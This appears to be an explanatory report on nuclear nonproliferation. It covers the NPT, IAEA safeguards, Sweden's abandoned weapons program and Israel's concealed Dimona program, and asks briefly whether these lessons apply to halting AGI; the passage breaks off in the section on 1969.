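# Nuclear nonproliferation: why some states gave up weapons programs, and whether the same conditions hold for AGI

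## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires and why bombs are hard to make in secret

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states that do not have them. Its main treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections the treaty relies on. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put their combined holdings at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian. A tenth state, South Africa, built six weapons and then dismantled them. A state's decision to end a weapons program or give up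 weapons it has is called a nuclear reversal. Most reversals came much earlier in a program than South Africa's.

Officials in the early 1960s feared that there would be far more than nine nuclear powers. In *The President's News Conference* of March 21, 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970, up from four at the time, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the upper figure to 25. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces these numbers to a secret memorandum that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a month before. McNamara named eight states that might acquire weapons by 1973 (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel) and expected many more to follow as the cost fell to a half or a fifth of its current level. Of these eight, only China and Israel had a weapon by 1973. India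 and South Africa acquired weapons later, and the other four never did.

Kennedy's famous figure is a poor guide to what the best-informed people expected. He was defending the stalled talks on a nuclear test ban, and he said this would happen "unless we are successful." In 1957 his country's intelligence agencies had thought it nearly certain that more and more countries would get the bomb over the next decade, according to the National Security Archive's guide to the declassified papers, *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005). By June 1963 they had changed their minds. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), prepared with other agencies, forecast no widespread proliferation within ten years. It expected political determination to matter more than wealth or technical skill. It also estimated how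 long each of eight capable countries would need to test a first device after deciding to build one.

| Country | CIA estimate, June 1963 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | No weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Built a weapon in secret by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Ended its weapons research |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | No weapon |
| India | 4–5 years | Tested a device in 1974 |
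| Italy | 5–6 years | No weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 years | No weapon |
| China | Possibly as early as 1964 | Tested in October 1964 |

Five of the eight never built a bomb, and Canada, which could have had one soonest, was among them.

People who want to halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, look to nuclear nonproliferation because it is a rare case in which dozens of states could have acquired a powerful technology and most did not. Carl Robichaud, who runs grantmaking on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, drew the comparison in Asterisk magazine in 2023 and noted that OpenAI's founders had already suggested "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts."

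### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

Knowledge of how a bomb works began to leak almost as soon as the first one was built, but fissile material has stayed scarce. Every nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Neither can be mined, so a state has to make them in industrial facilities.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238, which is useless as the core of a bomb, and about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 3 to 5 percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. The two kinds of atom behave alike chemically and differ in weight by little more than 1 percent, so a plant must sort them by that small difference and repeat the process many times. The early plants pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, filled enormous halls and used as much electricity as a city. The CIA expected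 investments including one of these plants, at Pierrelatte in France, to raise French military nuclear spending from about $330 million a year to $1.3 billion by 1966.

Centrifuges, which spin the gas, have since replaced the barriers. They need much less power and floor space. A centrifuge plant can pass for a warehouse, but it still leaves traces. Its builders must buy or machine unusual parts, often abroad, and it needs uranium that has been mined and converted to gas. It also sheds microscopic particles of enriched uranium, which settle on walls and floors, where inspectors can find them with cloth swipes years later.

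Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. To extract it, a state needs a second plant for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. Used fuel is so radioactive that operators must work by remote control behind heavy shielding. A reactor must release its heat into a river or the air, where satellites can detect it, and a reprocessing plant releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect downwind.

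The 1963 estimate is a fair test of how much outsiders can learn from such signs. Photographs had shown a closely guarded site in China with what analysts took to be a small reactor, a separation plant and a metal workshop. From the reactor's size, they calculated that it could supply no more than two weapons a year. From its probable start date, they concluded that a first test could come in early 1964 but was more likely late that year or after. China tested in October 1964, so the date was good, but the reasoning was wrong because the device used enriched uranium, and the analysts had listed a plant for weapon-grade uranium among what China still needed. Large plants are easy to see, but it is much harder to know what a plant is for or whether there is another one somewhere else.

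The same equipment also has civilian uses, which adds to the difficulty. By 1963 states without nuclear weapons had more than a hundred reactors running or under construction, mostly small research reactors, and the CIA's analysts wrote that the early stages of the plutonium route were "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program." Price was not much of an obstacle to a state with an industrial base. The analysts estimated that a minimal program, making one or two weapons a year, would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first explosion, with only $40 million to $50 million of that going to materials and plutonium production. A program for 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600 million or more before its first test. Sweden, Canada or Italy could have found these sums. The greater obstacle was that producing the material took years and required visible plants.

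The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity," the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, allowing for processing losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These deadlines are based on how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon.

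### The treaty's bargain

The NPT divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states. The first group consists of the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

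The treaty's core obligations are in Articles I and II. Article I bars the five recognized nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear states make them. The non-nuclear states promise in Article II not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help making them.

To verify compliance, Article III requires each non-nuclear state to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activity. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though all of them let the agency into some civilian plants under separate agreements. Article III also bars every member from exporting nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards will cover the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, based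 its common export limits on this rule.

The non-nuclear states got two things in return. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promises them access to technology. Article VI obliges all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and requires talks rather than results, and the nuclear and non-nuclear states have argued over that distinction ever since.

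Governments saw the inequality from the beginning. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a collection of American documents from the negotiations, shows Italy unhappy about the "second-class status" of the non-nuclear states, Australia worried that security in the western Pacific might worsen, and India wary of both China and Pakistan. American advisers also thought the five could not ignore their half of the deal. In the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, written after China's first test, they judged it unlikely that other states would abstain indefinitely while Washington and Moscow continued their arms race.

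Article X lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests." It must give three months' notice to the other members and to the UN Security Council and state what the events are, but nobody has to accept its reasons. Only North Korea has ever used this provision, and it tested its first weapon three years later. But according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, no state has managed to produce a weapon while it was inside the treaty and under its safeguards. Article X also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

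### Obeying the treaty and staying close to a weapon

A state can keep all of these promises and still have what is called latency, the ability to build a weapon fairly quickly without having built one. Article II forbids the manufacture of a weapon but does not define manufacture. Article IV lets members enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. By the time a plant has enriched uranium to the level a power reactor uses, it has done well over half of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

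A government can enrich uranium under the IAEA's cameras, store the product, train its engineers, and put off the decision to build a bomb until its security worsens. Robichaud, in Asterisk, describes such a state as "a screw's turn" from a weapon, and counts about two dozen states that keep some of this capability, called latency, as a hedge. Before the treaty existed, CIA analysts expected more countries to run energy programs "right up to the threshold of a weapons capability," since these were easy to justify at home as a source of power and skills. They thought Sweden and India were already doing so. Sweden stopped short of a weapon but India went on to build one, so latency alone is a poor guide to what a state will do.

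A second gap, which gets less attention, is that the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the IAEA and return the material to safeguards afterwards, but inspectors do not see it in the meantime.

The treaty's defenders can answer that latency under inspection is much better than latency without it. To turn a safeguarded stockpile into weapons, a state has to divert material, expel the inspectors or announce that it is leaving the treaty, and other governments will notice any of the three. That is a good answer as long as those governments have time to act. Three months' notice and a debate at the United Nations may be enough if the remaining work takes a year, but if it takes a few weeks, governments will find out at about the time the weapon is ready.

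### From declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards are the accounting, cameras and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. A state first signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, then declares all its nuclear material and hands over the design of each plant that handles it. Inspectors visit each plant and compare it with the design.

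The next step is accounting, which works much like a warehouse audit. Operators measure what enters and leaves each part of a plant and take stock about once a year, and the state sends the figures to the IAEA. Fuel at an ordinary reactor comes in solid assemblies that are easy to count, and none should be missing. Plants that handle powder, gas or liquid have to measure the material instead, and every measurement has an error. Suppose a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year and measures it to within 1 percent. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has taken any. This is the main technical reason enrichment and reprocessing plants worry inspectors more than reactors do.

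Inspections make up for the limits of accounting records. Inspectors count and weigh items, attach seals to containers, collect recordings from cameras that run between visits, and send samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna. If the figures do not match, they ask the state to explain. They can also request a special inspection at a place the state has not declared, but they cannot enter if the state refuses.

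If inspectors cannot settle a dispute, it goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The Board can call on the state to take urgent steps. If it finds the state in non-compliance, it reports the case to the Security Council, and only the Council can order sanctions or authorize force. The Council's five permanent members are also the five states that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, and any one of them can protect a violator with its veto. The treaty itself contains no penalties. CSIS acknowledges this but argues that other governments can still learn from inspections when and where to apply pressure. That is true, but the outcome then depends on who is willing to apply it.

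For two decades, inspectors in practice checked only what a state had declared, so a state that meant to cheat could simply not declare the plant it wanted to hide. CSIS distinguishes correctness from completeness. A declaration is correct if the state uses the listed plants and materials as it claims, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The discovery of Iraq's hidden program in 1991 showed that checking correctness was not enough. Between 1991 and 1993 the Board confirmed that the IAEA had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material too, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency more information and access for that purpose.

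Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol has to report its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (including research that uses no nuclear material), every building on a nuclear site, the workshops that make centrifuge parts and similar equipment, its trade in such equipment, and its plans for the next ten years. A secret program needs most of these things, and it is difficult to invent a false account of them that is consistent both internally and with exporters' reports and satellite images.

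The protocol also widens access. Inspectors can go to any place on a nuclear site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there on another visit, and they can visit the mines and workshops on the list. They can also ask to take swipe, soil or water samples at a location they choose, but a state that cannot let them in need only make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a nearby location or in some other way. States may also shield commercial or military secrets during a visit. Inspectors therefore cannot go wherever they want whenever they want, and they still need some reason to pick one warehouse over thousands of others. The protocol was in force in 140 states when Robichaud wrote in 2023. In the rest, the agency's ability to rule out a hidden plant remains weak.

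The treaty now has 191 states parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and all three have nuclear weapons. South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has not joined either, but it has no significant nuclear program. The total of 191 includes North Korea, because the other parties have never formally settled whether its withdrawal took effect.

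## Sweden: a capable democracy that decided not to build

In 1963 the CIA thought Sweden could test a nuclear device within two or three years of deciding to build one. Swedish researchers had been studying nuclear weapons for almost eighteen years by then, and their government had still not decided whether to build them. Sweden belonged to no alliance and faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic. Its commanders wanted small "tactical" weapons, mainly to use against an invading force, and hoped they would also deter an attack.

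*Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001) reconstructs the program from the declassified files of the Swedish National Defence Research Institute. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate commissioned the work to help it show the IAEA, under the Additional Protocol, that all weapons research had ended. Given that purpose, the inspectorate would probably have preferred a tidier account than Jonter's.

### A bomb as a by-product of nuclear power

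The defense institute was four months old when the atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. Eleven days later the military's representative on its council asked for an account of the new weapon. In December 1945 Gustaf Ljunggren, who ran the institute's chemistry department, proposed the plan that guided Swedish work for almost two decades. Sweden would build reactors for energy and get plutonium as a by-product, whereas the Americans had built a bomb first and got nuclear power as a spin-off. In 1947 the government set up a company, AB Atomenergi, to develop the reactors, and two years later the company and the institute agreed to share their results.

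The planners wanted a supply chain that no foreign government could inspect or cut off. Sweden had plenty of low-grade uranium in its shale. A reactor can run on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant, if it contains a suitable material to slow the neutrons. From 1953 the Swedes favored heavy water for this, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen. They expected to buy it from Norway or produce it themselves.

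By 1955 the institute's researchers had concluded that Sweden could make a weapon if it had the plutonium. Jonter therefore dates Swedish latency to that year, two years earlier than the standard literature does. But getting the plutonium was the hard part, and the planners' estimates of the time to a first weapon shrank little. Where they gave a number of years, the table counts from the year they made the estimate.

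| Year of estimate | First weapon expected | Cost in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 1956 or later | 450 million |
| 1955 | 1963–65, perhaps two years sooner in a hurry | 250–350 million to build, plus 30–45 million a year |
| 1958 | 1966 | 120 million for the research alone |
| 1962 | 1972 | 1.1–2 billion for 100 weapons |
| 1965 | About 1970–71 | 1.95 billion for 100 weapons |

Sweden was at least eight years from a bomb in 1948 and still five and a half years away in 1965. The program depended on civilian reactors, which were repeatedly delayed. The first power reactor, at Ågesta near Stockholm, started only in 1963, and it relied partly on American heavy water that Sweden could not use for weapons without breaking an agreement with Washington. The second, at Marviken, never went into operation. Sweden never built a reprocessing plant. The institute only ever handled about 0.7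 kilograms of plutonium, less than a tenth of the IAEA's significant quantity, and had borrowed it from abroad.

Swedes have argued about how close the country came to building a nuclear weapon. In 1985 the journalist Christer Larsson claimed that Sweden had been six months away in 1965. Jonter rejects this because Sweden still lacked the plants and the uninspected heavy water, but he thinks it could probably have produced a first weapon within two years. Even two years is hard to reconcile with the military's own estimate of five and a half years, or with a 1961 estimate of four years for the reprocessing plant alone. Sweden might have built a single crude device before it could begin regular production, but that device would also have needed plutonium. The CIA's estimate looks too short for the same reason. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter 2010) uses the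 safer wording "within a few years."

### Freedom of action

Until 1954 only a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists discussed the bomb. That year the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons, and the parties had to take sides. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) traces the political debate. The Conservatives were in favor, the Liberals leaned that way, and the governing Social Democrats were split. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had studied physics and read the scientific papers himself, at first wanted the weapons. The Federation of Social Democratic Women, led by Inga Thorsson, became their strongest opponent.

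In February 1956 Erlander asked his party's board not to decide yet. He argued that Sweden knew too little about production, and that a Swedish bomb would complicate the disarmament talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. Thorsson announced that her federation would oppose the bomb in public, and she and the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström walked out. The board postponed the decision until 1958.

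By 1958, the institute had prepared two research programs. The "device program" would lead to a weapon, while the "protection program" would study how to defend the country against other states' weapons. On the government's advice, parliament chose the protection program in July and left the question of a Swedish bomb open, a policy politicians called "freedom of action." The two programs were more similar than their names suggest. The device program needed 395 people and 120 million kronor, and the protection program needed 283 people and 100 million. Both included making plutonium, although the protection program would not use weapons-grade material.

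The line between protection research and weapons design was never clear, because protecting a city from a bomb requires knowing what the bomb does, and much of that knowledge also helps in designing one. Parliament ruled out research aimed directly at design. In 1960 the government went further and forbade the institute to do research aimed at producing technical and economic information for manufacturing weapons. That spring and summer Atomenergi delivered a set of reports the institute had ordered on how to make weapons-grade plutonium in Sweden, including a detailed study of a factory that covered costs and staffing.

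From the 1962–63 budget year, the government's instructions no longer included the ban. Jonter found no document that explains why. He suspects that ministers wanted the research to go on and did not dare ask parliament for wider permission.

Larsson's articles accused an inner circle of deceiving parliament and even part of the cabinet. Olof Forssberg, a Defense Ministry lawyer who investigated for the government, answered in 1987 that the institute had always stayed within its limits. Jonter concludes that the institute overstepped the limits on a few occasions, that the government must have known, and that parliament could have learned of it through its defense committee, which had access to the secret papers, although most members never looked. A more charitable explanation is that the plutonium reports were really meant for the supreme commander, who was not bound by the ban. Jonter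 takes this seriously but asks what purpose the limits then served, and it is hard to see one apart from reassuring the public.

Postponement let supporters of the bomb go on preparing and opponents go on campaigning, but the campaign progressed much faster than work on the reactors. In 1958, 21 authors, academics and church leaders signed a petition that grew into a national action group. The group kept communists off its platforms so that nobody could dismiss it as a Soviet front. Unions, churches and temperance societies joined the opposition. Between 1954 and 1959, Swedish newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the nuclear weapons question.

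In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes supported a national bomb and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965, support had fallen to 17 percent, with 69 percent against. Meanwhile, Erlander had put supporters and opponents on a party committee, which reported in December 1959 that the country could wait until at least the mid-1960s. Delays in the reactor program made that advice easier to follow, because Sweden still lacked the material for a weapon.

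In 1962 a military study group also recommended postponing the final decision on nuclear weapons, but only until Sweden had made enough preparations to add them quickly. If Soviet behavior had become more threatening, the same policy of delay could have helped Sweden build a bomb sooner instead of leading to restraint.

Erlander's intentions are hard to determine. He dated his first doubts to 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable, but he did not say so in public. Some of the evidence comes from memoirs he published in 1976, when Sweden was already famous for promoting disarmament, and they may make his hesitation look more purposeful than it was.

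### What ended the program

Sweden's plans for nuclear weapons effectively ended in 1966, two years before it signed the NPT. In 1965 the defense staff asked for money to prepare for production, so that Sweden could build weapons sooner if it decided to. The government refused in its 1966 budget, and parliament agreed. Jonter treats this as the moment Sweden gave up its plans, and *Sweden Without the Bomb* (Cole 1994) also dates the first step away from the bomb to the mid-1960s. Signing the treaty therefore cannot have caused the reversal, though the negotiations before it may have helped. Sweden had sat on the disarmament committee in Geneva since 1962, and even that year's military study group, which wanted the bomb, accepted that Sweden should destroy its plants if states agreed on an international ban.

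The split in Erlander's party and the women's campaign fit the dates of the postponements very well. They also explain why ministers avoided a new vote on research in the early 1960s. They explain the refusal in 1966 less directly, since the party had been split for ten years by then. Public opinion had changed, though, and that made a refusal safe.

Cost is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The 1962 group calculated that 100 weapons would take 5 percent of the defense budget if Sweden built them between 1965 and 1975, and 2.7 percent if it spread the work over fifteen years. It saw no risk of significant cuts to other weapons. The group's members wanted the bomb, so they had a reason to make it look affordable, but their figures don't suggest that it would have ruined the conventional forces. The services quarreled over who would pay, because the army and navy expected the air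 force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared losing funds for its new fighter.

That rivalry helped break up the military consensus, as did a shift in American thinking under Kennedy away from massive nuclear strikes at the start of a war. In 1965 the supreme commander stopped asking for nuclear weapons and called the decision a political one. Jonter's later article presents this as a retreat, but the documents in his earlier report show that it was a limited one. That same year, senior officers discussed spending 50 million kronor on construction work and stocks of raw materials such as heavy water. The supreme commander's change of position also came four years after Erlander had privately changed his mind. It probably made the government's refusal easier but was not the reason for it.

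American fuel did more damage to the plan. In the late 1950s the United States lowered its price for enriched uranium, and buyers had to promise not to use it for weapons. Reactors that ran on this fuel were cheaper than heavy-water reactors burning Swedish uranium. After the 1962 study named Marviken as the source of plutonium, defense planners learned that the reactor would probably run on American fuel, which would bring American inspectors. By 1965 the civilian program took no account of military needs, so plutonium could no longer be Ljunggren's by-product, and a bomb would have required its own reactor as well as a reprocessing plant. American fuel was only part of the reason, since Atomenergi's engineers had already reported in January 1958 that a reactor built only for weapons plutonium would be simpler and cheaper than one that also produced power.

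It is less certain that Washington cut its prices to stop countries like Sweden from building weapons. In January 1963 Glenn Seaborg, who headed the American atomic energy commission, denied this to the Swedish chemist Jan Rydberg. When Seaborg then asked whether Sweden was planning a weapon, Rydberg said that it had no such program, but that its protection research would be useful if it ever wanted one. Jonter left the American motive open in 2001, but wrote in 2019 that the purpose was to restrain proliferation. His later view is plausible, since the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy committee, had decided by 1960 to oppose a Swedish bomb.

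The idea that Sweden relied on American protection has the weakest support. A 1960 National Security Council paper did say that if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone, the United States should be prepared to help as part of a NATO or United Nations response, but Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government. He believes that Swedish commanders sensed the change and came to assume that the American nuclear umbrella covered them. If so, they were slow to assume it, because in February 1962 the military study group still warned that a nation unwilling to run risks had "no option but subjugation." Such an assumption may explain why officers and Conservatives later gave up so quietly. Washington had more tangible leverage through missiles, since Sweden had permission to buy and manufacture American ones and did not want to lose that permission.

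The fuel policy and the campaign at home seem to have mattered most, and neither would have worked without the delay. Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal without Erlander's skill. That may be right, but the archives cannot show what another prime minister would have done.

### From the NPT to NATO's nuclear exercises

In 1968 parliament approved a defense bill that declared nuclear weapons contrary to Sweden's interests. The government signed the NPT on August 19 of that year and ratified it in January 1970. The institute moved people and equipment from weapons work to materials research, and by 1972 it had closed and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory. Some of its weapons researchers became advisers on disarmament. Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's disarmament diplomacy from the early 1960s, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1982.

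Outsiders can check how Sweden's program ended better than how it began. The institute kept no detailed records of its nuclear material before 1956, and Jonter considers it almost impossible to establish how much uranium and heavy water it used until then. Sweden could not give a complete account even though it was opening its archives voluntarily and had nothing left to hide.

Sweden joined NATO in March 2024 and took a seat in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. In October 2025, Swedish Gripen fighters practiced escorting NATO's nuclear missions for the first time, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. In January 2026, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson disclosed that Sweden had held very early talks with France and Britain on nuclear cooperation (Breaking Defense, 2026). *Sweden opens historic nuclear dialogue with France (between lights and shadows)* (Barone, 2026) quotes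 him as saying that as long as dangerous countries have nuclear weapons, "sound democracies must also have access to nuclear weapons." Defense Minister Pål Jonson has said that strengthening NATO's arsenal is a way to secure peace and avoid nuclear blackmail (Omni, *Nato stärker sina kärnvapen som svar på ryska hotet*).

Kristersson appears to mean allied weapons when he says "access." Nordic Defence Sector reported that in a March 2026 joint statement with Denmark's prime minister, he called NATO's mutual defense clause the foundation and French deterrence a subject for dialogue. A French-Swedish steering group first met on April 23, according to *Sweden and France held a meeting in the Nuclear Steering Group* (Swedish Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

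When President Emmanuel Macron visited Stockholm on August 31, Kristersson said they had discussed how French nuclear forces could protect Europe, and Macron said Sweden wanted to be part of France's plan for "forward deterrence." The Russian news agency Interfax went further than these quotes in its headline, *Швеция рассматривает возможность размещения французского ядерного оружия* ("Sweden is considering hosting French nuclear weapons"). On October 9 the Swedish government announced that Gripen fighters would join Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise, from October 13 (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026). Neither the leaders' quoted remarks, the headline nor the government's announcement proposed that Sweden build its own bomb.

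## Israel: an arsenal built outside the treaty and never declared

Israel started its nuclear program about ten years after Sweden and had a weapon about ten years later. After a secret agreement in 1957, France and Israel built a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, to produce plutonium, and a six-story underground plant of French design to separate it. Sweden never built a reprocessing plant of this kind. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) reports that few people knew about the agreement and fewer still about the underground plant. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli program, and William Burr, who directs nuclear documentation at the National Security Archive, have edited a series of collections of declassified American records on the case.

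Israel sought nuclear weapons to ensure its survival. David Ben-Gurion, its first prime minister, led a small country with hostile neighbors and no treaty ally. In a letter to Kennedy in May 1963, he compared Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, with Hitler and wrote that Israel's Jews might face extermination if Nasser defeated their army. That spring he also asked for a security guarantee, a promise to defend Israel, first from Washington and Moscow together and then from Washington alone. Kennedy refused because he expected it to damage American relations with the Arab states. A few months earlier, he had told Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, that the United States would come to Israel's support if it were invaded, but he said so privately.

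Robert Komer, Kennedy's Middle East adviser, thought Israel would go ahead with the program without an American security guarantee, and he wanted to offer one in exchange for a freeze on nuclear weapons and missiles. The CIA's analysts doubted this would work, since Ben-Gurion had said that neither a guarantee nor an alliance would be enough without "adequate independent strength." Kennedy never offered an explicit guarantee, so nobody can be sure whether one would have stopped the program. But the reactor at Dimona was nearly finished by then, and Ben-Gurion would probably have accepted the guarantee and kept the reactor.

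Israel had no public debate like Sweden's. In December 1960 Ben-Gurion told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science. Shimon Peres, the deputy defense minister, ran the project, and Israel's Atomic Energy Commission had little part in it. But senior officials disagreed in 1963 about whether to let Americans inspect the reactor. Peres saw no reason for a sovereign state to admit inspectors from a country that had not helped build it, while Avraham Harman, the ambassador in Washington, wanted to satisfy a valuable friend. Teddy Kollek, who ran the prime minister's office, told an American diplomat that many Israelis thought it short-sighted not to move toward being able to build a weapon quickly.

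### Kennedy's demand for inspections

The United States discovered the reactor in late 1960. On December 2, a committee of intelligence analysts correctly reported that the complex included a plutonium separation plant. In *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, Burr and Cohen (2024) write that they know of no other American report from before the late 1960s in which analysts stated this outright. In later estimates, analysts treated the plant as something Israel had not yet decided whether to build. Perhaps only a few people ever had access to the first report.

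American scientists visited Dimona in 1961 and again in 1962, when they stayed for 45 minutes. In April 1963 Kennedy asked for two visits a year, because State Department officials thought annual inspections could miss a whole load of fuel. A research reactor would need fresh fuel about every two years, but an operator who wanted as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible would change it about every six months. The officials also wanted to get in before the reactor started up, because parts of it would be inaccessible afterwards.

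Ben-Gurion put off a clear answer for weeks. Kennedy's letters, which the National Security Archive (2019) published in full, grew blunter, and he eventually warned that America's "commitment to and support of Israel" could be "seriously jeopardized" if it could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned on June 16, before the American ambassador could deliver the last of these letters. He never explained why. Some Israeli politicians blamed the pressure over Dimona, but his aide Yitzhak Navon dismissed the idea. Kennedy then sent nearly the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, who took more than six weeks to reply. Eshkol accepted regular visits in principle and promised one before the reactor started up, but he did not commit to two a year.

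When the Americans came on January 18, 1964, their hosts told them the reactor had started up three weeks earlier. But the Hebrew website of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission dates the start of operations to July 1963. If that date is right, the reactor was already running when Eshkol made his promise in August.

### What the visitors saw at Dimona

American teams visited once a year from 1964 to 1969. The table compares the findings of the four best-documented visits with what Cohen and Burr have since established about the program.

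| Visit | What the Americans reported | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964 | No sign of weapons work, but an "ambitious project" for a country like Israel | The reactor may have been running for six months |
| January 1965 | "No near term possibility" of a weapons program | Israel completed the underground plant by that year |
| 1966 | A "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kilograms of plutonium since the last visit | Israel began producing weapons-grade plutonium by that year |
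| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant existed or was under construction | Israel assembled its first devices about a month later |

Before each visit, Dimona's staff spent weeks disguising the site. The director, Emanuel Manes Pratt, told the first team in 1961 that Israel wanted experience for a future nuclear power industry, and his staff kept to that story. In 1964 the Israelis showed their visitors a space about 50 feet square where they meant to put a small reprocessing plant, and said the cost had delayed it. This may have been a deliberate diversion, since it gave them an innocent way to talk about reprocessing.

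The used fuel was the best clue to Dimona's purpose, and the Americans relied on France for it. The French foreign minister had told Kennedy that Israel must return the uranium France supplied, and Eshkol had repeated this in writing. In 1965 Pratt told the visitors that the fuel would probably go back to France. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel never returned any of it and reprocessed the reactor's core every six months, the same interval that had worried the State Department. Israel had also bought uranium that France did not control, probably from Argentina.

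Better inspectors would have had much the same trouble. Dimona has never been under IAEA safeguards, and the Americans were guests who could not audit the plant's records. Before the visits began, Algie Wells of the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that without those records, the visits could give no assurance that Israel was not using the material for weapons. After the 1964 visit, the team proposed spending two days on site, a week apart, so members could compare notes in between, but added that even this would not prove the site was peaceful. The 1969 team could not make a full examination, and some members complained that their own government did not support a real inspection.

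American officials also heard claims about the program from people other than the visitors. In January 1965 Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats in Tel Aviv that he was almost certain Israel had begun a weapons project, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception*. In February 1967 several Israelis told the embassy that Israel had finished or would soon finish a separation plant at Dimona, and was six to eight weeks from a bomb. In a memorandum, Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, doubted the timing but wanted the next team to look into the claims. It is unclear whether the April team knew of the memorandum.

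As war approached in the late spring of 1967, Israel assembled two or three devices at a site away from Dimona. In 1963, CIA analysts had expected Israel to have a very limited capability by 1967 or 1968, which was about right. But they assumed that Israel would first explicitly decide to build a weapon and then need to test it, so they were watching for events that didn't happen.

### What Nixon and Meir agreed in 1969

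Israel's official formula began as an answer Peres improvised. In April 1963 Kennedy came upon him in a White House corridor, apparently by arrangement with an aide, took him into the Oval Office and asked about nuclear weapons. Peres said Israel would not introduce them to the region, "and certainly we will not be the first."

The United States and Israel never agreed on what "introduce" meant. In November 1968, while negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets, Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Warnke argued that a state introduced nuclear weapons once it possessed all the parts of one. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, answered that only a test or a public acknowledgment would count. President Lyndon Johnson had told Warnke not to press the point.

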